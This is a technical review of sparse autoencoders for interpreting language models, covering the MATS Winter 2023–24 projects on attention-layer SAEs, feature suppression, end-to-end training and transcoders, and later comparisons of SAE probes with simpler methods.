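# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: the MATS Winter 2023–24 projects and later tests of the method

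## The problem of decomposing activations, and how the MATS streams took it up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long, learned list. Researchers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). For every token it reads, a language model computes a series of vectors called activations, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers mostly mean nothing to a human reader, and SAEs are meant to fix that. Each entry on an SAE's list, called a *latent*, has a direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language.

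The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. It became popular in the autumn of 2023, and that winter several research groups studied it in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. Nobody knew then whether the concepts SAEs find belong to the model or are artefacts of the method and the text. Researchers have argued over this question in much of the later work on SAEs.

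### Polysemantic units and superposition

These language models are transformers, which consist of a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, whose *heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, whose *neurons* process each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that passes from one block to the next.

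Interpreting a language model one neuron or attention head at a time sometimes works, but these units are often polysemantic, meaning that each serves several unrelated roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also warns that polysemanticity is easy to miss, because many such neurons appear to have a single role if one checks only the texts that activate them most strongly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attention head can also do different jobs on different inputs. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect the coordinates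 of the residual stream to correspond to concepts at all.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, and the hypothesis takes it to be a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues built a miniature network to show how this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It squeezes a list *x* of *n* feature strengths into a smaller space of *m* dimensions and then estimates the original list from the result:

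$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column *i* of *W* is the direction $w_i$ that stands for feature *i*, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplied out, the estimate for feature *i* before the ReLU is

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i$$

The sum in the middle is interference, the leakage from all the other features. A network that represents no more than *m* features can eliminate this leakage by putting their directions at right angles. With more than *m* features, the directions have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for the same toy model.

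An invented example shows why overlapping directions can still be useful. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with unit-length directions 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a dot product of −0.5, and there is no bias. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the estimates are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU corrects both errors by setting the negative values to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Three features can therefore share two dimensions with little error as long as they rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most text, so it is plausible that a real model represents features this way.

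How much of this carries over from toy models to real networks is a matter of judgement. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that its small networks develop both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, as real networks do. It presents superposition itself as likely to generalise, and the geometry as much less certain to.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though no features are in superposition. Bricken and colleagues believe this is why their attempts to train models with sparse, interpretable neurons failed, and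 they turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### The autoencoder and its scores

If superposition holds, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to find that set. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. There are more feature strengths to recover than numbers in the activation, so the problem can be solved only because few features are active at once. Even then, recovering the strengths exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling on the SAE, which scales to billions of activations. They also saw an advantage in the SAE being about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot extract.

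In their version, an SAE maps an activation *x* to a list *f* of latent strengths, and maps that list back to an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder, on the left, decides which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions, which are the columns of $W_d$, each multiplied by its latent's strength. The *b* terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

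$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The squared error rewards an accurate copy. The L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths, rewards using few latents, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that the penalty has the unwanted side effect of shrinking the strengths of the latents that remain. The dictionary directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

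This loss does not directly reward finding the model's own features. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering those features as a separate goal that needs its own evidence. Cunningham and colleagues could cite earlier work by Sharkey and others, in which an L1 penalty recovered the directions used to generate artificial data, but nobody knows a language model's true features, so its results can't be checked in the same way.

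So researchers fall back on indirect scores. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and lower means sparser. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 intact, 8.0 with zeros and 4.0 with the SAE in place. Zeros raise the loss by 5.0 and the SAE raises it by 1.0, so loss recovered is 80%. The score is high even though the model is clearly worse, because 0% is set at the loss with zeros. With losses in natural logarithms, a rise from 3.0 to 4.0 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct next token has dropped to about 37% of what it was.

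*Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of a model's computation to see what changes. To ablate one latent, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation and runs the rest of the model as usual. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the SAE's reconstruction error should stay in the activation during this edit, because otherwise the measured effect includes the effect of removing that error. Even then, ablating a latent that the model uses may change nothing if the model has a second route to the same answer.

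A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a known concept, trained on labelled examples of activations or latents. It is the obvious alternative to an SAE when researchers can name the concept in advance. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

### The field in late 2023

Two papers published a month apart persuaded many people that the method worked. The first, by Cunningham and colleagues, appeared in September 2023. It came partly out of an earlier round of MATS, and Lee Sharkey was a co-author. They trained SAEs mostly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They scored each latent by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then use the description to predict how strongly it would fire on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual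 activations.

Scores varied widely between latents. Of the first five in one early-layer dictionary, the latent for words with "W" scored 0.55, the one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one vaguely described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the latents still scored higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. The authors suspected that the automatic scoring was partly responsible, because latents in late layers may be easier to interpret by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

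They also tested for causal effects on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". Overwriting latents with their values from a sentence with a different name moved the model's predictions towards those for that sentence, and took fewer edits than doing the same with PCA directions. Sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well, so their edits stopped further short of the target.

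In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a simpler model in more depth, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and did most of their close study on one with 4,096. One author rated samples of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a guess about the meaning. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

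Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron behaved similarly. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A dictionary for a second transformer, which had been trained from a different random initialization, contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

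The dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest reached 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to take both figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percent would take more latents than the last, and they did not believe that every latent was clean. Activations also reflect the training text as well as the model, so a dictionary could in principle pick up patterns that belong to the text alone. They had two pieces of evidence against this. A dictionary for a copy of the model with shuffled weights had many latents for single tokens but few others they could interpret. The latents' effects on the output also matched their descriptions, although SAE training does not use those effects. This is good evidence that the model uses the latents they examined closely, but much weaker evidence for the thousands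 they did not. They stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description.

### The programme and its mentors

This literature was available to the new MATS cohort. By MATS's count, the winter programme had 63 scholars, chosen from 429 applicants, and 20 mentors. Most of the scholars worked in Berkeley from January to mid-March 2024, each on a research project under a mentor, and could apply for a four-month extension.

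Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, ran his own selection process for his MATS stream. Thirty people joined a remote training phase in late November 2023, which consisted of three weeks of lectures, reading groups and live research sessions, followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose mainly on the results of the sprint. Ten people went on to the Berkeley phase, where the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. Two weeks is enough to train an SAE on a small model and examine the results closely, and the format favoured questions that could be studied in that time.

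The mentors' requests survive only in later copies of the programme's web pages. A September 2025 copy of MATS's *AI Interpretability* combines statements of different ages. Sharkey's seems to be among the oldest, since it treats the two papers of autumn 2023 as recent progress. Sharkey, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that this progress had made him as open to applied projects as to fundamental ones, and he suggested SAEs for audio and vision models. He listed "What is a feature?" as an open question. His fundamental questions also included how to make sure that dictionary directions "actually are used by the network" and not merely recoverable from it. The SAE loss does not test this, because it ignores everything the model does after the activation, and work in his stream later changed the training objective to address the problem.

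Adrià Garriga-Alonso, of the research organisation FAR AI, approached the problem through measurement. His "MATS 2024" scholars built benchmarks with known answers, including one that tests whether SAEs retrieve the "true" features that a model computes with. His entry in the 2025 copy looks back on this work, so it covers the results more than the original brief.

In the same copy, Nanda leaves the choice of question open but asks applicants to be sceptical of their own results, because in interpretability "it is easy to trick yourself". He far prefers a small, rigorous claim to a bold, overconfident one. He also highly values a deep understanding of a model's internals, even when the question is very narrow. By December 2025, the description of his stream on MATS's *Neel Nanda* page was more relaxed about method, accepting either looking inside the model or simply reading its written reasoning,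 "whatever is the right tool for the job".

According to Kissane and colleagues, Nanda also came up with the idea for the cohort's best-known SAE project. Earlier SAE work had focused on the residual stream and the MLP layers. Attention layers were still hard to interpret, and one of the two-week sprints tried SAEs on their outputs.

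## Inspecting attention layers with sparse autoencoders

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski spent their sprint on a single SAE, for the second attention layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model that Nanda had built for interpretability research. They could interpret many of its latents, so over the following months they trained an SAE for each of the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small. OpenAI released that model, which has about 100 million parameters, in 2019. Each SAE took a night to train on one GPU. *Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collects the four forum posts in which they and their supervisors, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, reported the work. Joseph Bloom added an SAE for the larger Gemma-2B, and Kissane and colleagues presented the resulting paper at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference.

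SAEs were in wide use by then, so the researchers saw their main contribution as showing that SAEs help answer open questions about attention, not as applying them to attention layers. In three investigations, they used the SAE to form a hypothesis and then tested it with experiments that did not involve SAEs, so those tests would still stand if the SAEs turned out to be flawed.

### Tracing a latent to heads and tokens

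An attention head first gives a weight to every token up to the current one. These weights are its *attention pattern*. It then multiplies each token's *value vector* by that token's weight and adds up the results. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers this way. The layer joins these 12 outputs into one vector of 768 numbers, and a final linear map turns it into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

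Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the joined vector of head outputs, before the final map. A separate SAE for each head could have missed features that several heads produce together. An SAE on the layer's final output should find much the same features as theirs, because the final map is linear, but that map mixes the heads' contributions. In the joined vector they stay separate, with the first 64 numbers coming from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on.

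The dictionary direction $d_i$ of latent *i* therefore splits into one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots$, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the latent. The share of head *k* is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|_2}$$

If a layer has three heads and the slices have lengths 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. This *head attribution* is quick to compute but crude, because it uses only the SAE's weights and not what the heads do on actual text.

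*Direct feature attribution* takes the text into account. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constant offsets, a latent's strength is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_i$ with the joined vector. That product is a sum over heads, and each head's output is itself a sum over earlier tokens. The contribution of the token at position *s* to a latent at position *t* is therefore

$$c_i(s) = \sum_j A_j(t,s)\; w_{i,j} \cdot v_j(s)$$

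where $A_j(t,s)$ is the weight that head *j* gives to position *s* and $v_j(s)$ is the value vector there. The calculation treats the attention pattern as fixed. It shows which tokens supplied the information, but not why the head attended to them.

One latent in GELU-2L fires when a token that was earlier followed by "board" occurs again, as when "blackboard" is followed later by "black". Predicting that the earlier continuation will repeat is called *induction*, and attention heads that do this are called induction heads. Direct feature attribution assigned 94% of the variance in this latent's strength to head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero), a known induction head. Most of the information came from earlier "board" tokens, and nearly all of it did when the latent fired strongly. Ablating the latent mainly harmed predictions of "board". The latent did not fire when "board" was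 predictable for another reason, as after "fingernails on a chalk".

Such attributions can also be chained together. The *recursive* version of the method breaks the value vector at an important token into latents of a residual-stream SAE, finds which earlier attention layers produced those latents, and repeats the process. On the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", it traced information about "Dave" through the word "is" to the end of the sentence. The trace is only partial. At "is", the largest contribution came from the residual-stream SAE's reconstruction error. The latent chosen for the next step got its largest contribution from an MLP layer, where the method has to stop because MLP layers are not linear.

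### How good the dictionaries were

These were the scores in 2024:

| Attention layers | Latents per SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Sampled latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, second layer | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | 24,576 or 49,152 | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97%, average 80% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The last column is based on human ratings of only 30 latents per layer. Two of the authors looked at the 20 texts on which each latent fired most strongly, a random sample of weaker activations, and the latent's effect on the output. They counted a latent as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern throughout. They left out *dead* latents, which never fired on 100,000 inputs. With so few latents, the figure for any one layer is imprecise. Layer 8 of GPT-2 Small had the lowest figure, 60%, with a 95% confidence interval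 of 41% to 77%. The authors also did not rate a control set, such as latents from an SAE trained on a randomised model, so it is hard to say how impressive 80% is.

Loss recovered can mislead when comparing SAEs on attention layers with SAEs on the residual stream, because it is measured relative to the loss when the activations are zeroed. Zeroing the whole residual stream raises the loss far more than zeroing one attention layer, so a residual-stream SAE can score higher even if inserting it raises the loss by more. Kissane and colleagues advise reporting the raw losses as well.

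The latents fell into recognisable families. Some track a local context, such as being inside a question that starts with "Which", and others track a broad topic, such as pets. In GPT-2 Small, some latents continue a number sequence, and one completes phrases like "two and a half". The induction family was especially large. In GELU-2L, head 1.6 had a share of at least 60% in 586 latents, and 450 of these passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 control latents. Each was mostly specific to one continuation, such as "board". If a model has one such latent for every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, the dictionary needs to be very large.

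It may also be a sign that the SAE is splitting up something simpler. In *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that each latent of an attention-output SAE can write in only one direction. Copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared takes many directions, so the SAE has to spread this copying over many latents, although it may be better understood as a single behaviour.

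### Heads with several jobs

To find out what each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads does, Krzyzanowski examined the ten latents with the largest share attributed to that head. All ten were closely related for 14 heads, and all but one or two were for another eight. Four heads had exactly two kinds of latents. Krzyzanowski concluded that about 90% of the heads have more than one function.

Without using the SAE, the researchers checked whether one head, 10.2, has two roles. Its top latents suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. The researchers wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks, so it does have both roles.

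The 90% figure is less certain. The authors regard it as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten latents look alike may have other jobs that appear only in lower-ranked latents. But the figure also depends on what is treated as one job. All ten latents of head 5.10 track the context of the text, yet Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. Luger and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a newer model, Claude Haiku 3.5. One head helps to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow dialogues, and it responds to different features in each case. But features for the relevant content end up close together inside the head, and the researchers' best guess is that the head does one general thing. A count based on top latents could easily label such a head polysemantic.

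They also found a head that clearly does several jobs. It links the two parts of years that the tokeniser splits (1776 becomes "1" and "776"), links the pieces of long words, and helps to measure line length. They add that a head can do this without superposition, because it has many output directions and can use different ones for different jobs.

### Two induction heads in one layer

It was unclear why language models have many induction heads. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top latents for head 5.1 fired mostly when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "ABC ... AB", where the next token should be C. This suggested that head 5.1 requires a match of two or more tokens, while one token is enough for head 5.5.

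Kissane and colleagues tested this with the *induction score*, the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would predict. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with just one matching token. They then replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens in real text with long matches, leaving a match of only one token. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

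I find no serious weakness in this result as far as it goes.

The evidence for specialisation covers only two heads in one small model, GPT-2 Small, and earlier work on a two-layer model found long-match induction in both of the heads it examined. Specialisation explains why GPT-2 Small has these two heads, but not why models in general have so many induction heads.

### The positional signal in the IOI task

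In 2022 Kevin Wang and others worked out which heads of GPT-2 Small perform the IOI task ("John and Mary ... John gave a bottle to"). Some heads, including the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the last token, where it keeps the *name mover* heads from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. Part of the information concerns the position of the first "John", but the 2022 work did not establish how the model represents that position.

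Kissane and colleagues split the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" into latents and an error term, and ablated the latents one by one. They measured the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". Hundreds of latents fired at this position on at least some prompts, but only three reduced the gap by more than 0.2 on average when ablated. All three fire on repeated tokens, two when the earlier copy came before an "and" and the third when it came after one. They hypothesized that the "positional signal" is which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

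For the test, they ran the model on altered prompts and copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name into a run on the original prompt. They first changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs is 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Other replacements for "and" preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

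This is strong evidence that "and" matters much more than the distance between the names or their place in the text. The numbers, particularly the 68% for "plus", do not fully support the claim that "and" alone determines the signal. Some of what remained may also come from the identity of the repeated name, which the second version left unchanged.

The SAEs could not explain the whole task. Replacing the attention output with its reconstruction left the logit difference about the same in layers 1 to 6, but the difference fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In layers 9 to 11, which contain the name movers, it rose, and the model's predictions as a whole changed considerably. The authors suspect that the late layers need a latent for each name, and that most names are too rare for the SAE to learn. Layer 0 is perhaps more worrying, because its SAE had the best loss recovered, at 99%, which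 shows that a good average score did not guarantee that the SAE kept what this task needed.

### Explaining where heads attend

An attention-output SAE describes a layer's output but doesn't explain why its heads attend to particular tokens, which Kissane and colleagues identify as a major gap in their work. They also caution that most of the work concerns one small model and that many of their interpretations rest on subjective judgement.

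They began to address the gap for one part of the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using latents from two SAEs to break down how strongly a name mover head attends to the second name, the one after "and". Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variance in these attention scores. The pairs reduced attention to the second name when it was the repeated one and increased it when the first name was repeated, so the model works partly by directing attention to the right name as well as away from the wrong one.

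By 2026 Luger and colleagues could routinely do this kind of breakdown in Claude Haiku 3.5, using a dictionary of 10 million features. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", mainly because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Explanations of single examples can still miss the general rule a head follows. The head that links the two halves of a year attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which neither its attention patterns nor the breakdowns had revealed. Nobody yet has a method that faithfully decomposes a whole attention layer, including where it attends, into simple parts.

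### Latents that never fire

About a quarter of the latents in the sprint's first SAE were dead, and the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect it to the shape of the data. They measured how many dimensions the activations effectively fill:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

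Here $\sigma_k$ measures how widely the activations spread along their *k*-th principal direction. Four directions with equal spread give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total spread and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520 out of 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 60%, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keeping 39% of the attention output's directions was enough to recover over 99% of the loss. Other models showed a similar pattern, although the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output in two of six further combinations of model and text. The version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* accepted at ICML 2026 attributes the low rank to overlap between the spaces that different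 heads write to.

SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training starts with random directions, many of which fit poorly with the part of the space that the activations fill, but they acknowledge that they have not established the causal mechanism. They measured attention outputs after the final linear map, which compresses them further. The 2024 SAEs were trained on activations from before that map, so they probably had a milder form of the problem.

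Their remedy is to find the directions along which the activations vary most and initialise all the latents in the subspace they span. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, this cut the number of dead ones from about 16,000 to 4. An existing remedy, which adds a loss term to revive dead latents, left 55 dead and reconstructed the activations slightly less well. With a million latents, the new initialisation was not enough by itself, but combining it with an optimiser that updates only the latents in use reduced the dead share from 87% to below 1%.

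In a blind rating of 100 latents, interpretability scores did not differ significantly between SAEs trained with and without the new starting directions. The method also helped little when training began with many active latents and reduced their number gradually, because the directions drifted out of the subspace early in training.

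## Comparisons with other training methods and with simpler tools

The L1 penalty systematically makes active latents fire too weakly. One project in Sharkey's stream tried to correct this, and another trained the SAE to reproduce the model's predictions instead of its activations. A project in Nanda's stream trained a network to imitate a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. All three projects compared their results with standard SAEs. From 2025 on, researchers also compared SAEs with tools that need no dictionary, and the SAEs mostly performed worse.

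### Feature suppression

Suppose a feature has strength *g* whenever it is present, and a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to reproduce it. If the latent fires with strength *a*, the SAE's loss is

$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The derivative with respect to *a* is −2(*g* − *a*) + λ, which is zero at

$$a = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With *g* = 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8, where it is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a perfect copy, so training settles on a value that is too low. Every feature loses 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature of strength 0.5 comes out at 0.3, and one below 0.2 comes out at zero.

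Benjamin Wright, in Sharkey's stream, measured this *feature suppression* in SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the average reconstruction was only 84% to 89% as long as the original activation. To correct this, he fine-tuned the finished SAE without the sparsity penalty. He froze the encoder, so the same latents fired on the same text, and adjusted only their strengths and directions. When he let the encoder change too, far more latents fired.

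The fine-tuning reduced the squared error by 9% and the SAE's damage to the model's predictions by 24%, with damage measured in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Changing only the strengths reduced the error by 6% and the damage by 16%. Most of the damage remained, so shrinkage is probably not the main reason that SAEs lose information.

Several designs from 2024 choose the active latents differently or reorganise the dictionary:

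- Gated SAEs decide separately which latents fire and how strongly.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set only values below it to zero.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents on each input.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages the smallest to hold the most general concepts.

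In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have latents that fire on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so it penalizes a few very frequent latents no more than many rare ones. Adding a penalty on high firing rates removed most of these latents and made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

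### Training on the model's output

Because standard training ignores what later layers do with an activation, an SAE can spend many latents on patterns that hardly affect the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error and compared predictions instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

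Here *y* is the model's normal probability distribution over the next token, and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution when the SAE's output replaces the activation. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The model itself stays frozen.

An SAE trained this way might reach the right predictions by the wrong route, for example through a part of a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also penalises errors in the activations of all later layers. They compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to the model:

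| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both new versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve it. Their latents scored no worse than the standard SAE's on automated interpretability tests.

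Sharkey had asked whether the network uses the directions in the dictionary. These results show that a standard SAE uses many of its latents to represent details the model can do without, but not that the model uses the remaining directions. Two SAEs trained only to match the model's output, from different random starting points, learned quite different latents, so matching the output does not determine a unique dictionary. Their reconstructions also led to very different activations in later layers.

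The version with the extra penalty was stable across starting points and kept later activations much closer to normal, so its latents are better candidates for features the model uses. But the extra penalty is a reconstruction error, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may bring back some unimportant features.

### Transcoders

SAEs describe activations at single points in the model. To find out how an MLP layer turns one set of latents into the next, a researcher has to trace the effect through all its neurons, and the result depends on the input text. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, but still not know whether English surnames would do the same.

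Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a *transcoder*. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here *z* is the list of latent strengths. With transcoders in two layers, the direct contribution of latent *i* in the earlier layer to latent *j* in the later one, at the same token, is

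$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the earlier latent writes and $e_j$ is the direction that the later latent reads. Only the first factor depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent at strength 3 always adds 1.5 to the later one's strength before the ReLU. A researcher can therefore read a latent's possible causes from the weights, and then check which of them were active on a given text. The method can also follow paths through attention heads, but like the attention-layer work, it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

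To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out, without seeing any of the text, what some latents in GPT-2 Small respond to. They traced one latent back to others for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this from the text.

They also studied how the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one MLP layer, a few transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. The main latents respond to years in a certain range and raise the probability of the years that follow. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

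In a blind rating, 41 of 50 transcoder latents were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate for transcoders, so SAEs might do better with their own settings. The main advantage of transcoders is that their connections can be traced. A circuit found this way is part of the transcoder, so it describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates it accurately.

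### Probing for known concepts

If SAE latents match the model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a later MATS project with Nanda. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model.

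For each SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The main test imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the other five methods should improve the final result.

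With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing the probes on a different kind of text. The last two changes make the validation data unreliable, so in those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions.

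A latent can have a convincing label and still be too narrow. For example, a latent for "living room" almost perfectly identified English sentences containing the phrase, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

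In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used the highest value of each latent across the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the baseline use the whole prompt, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

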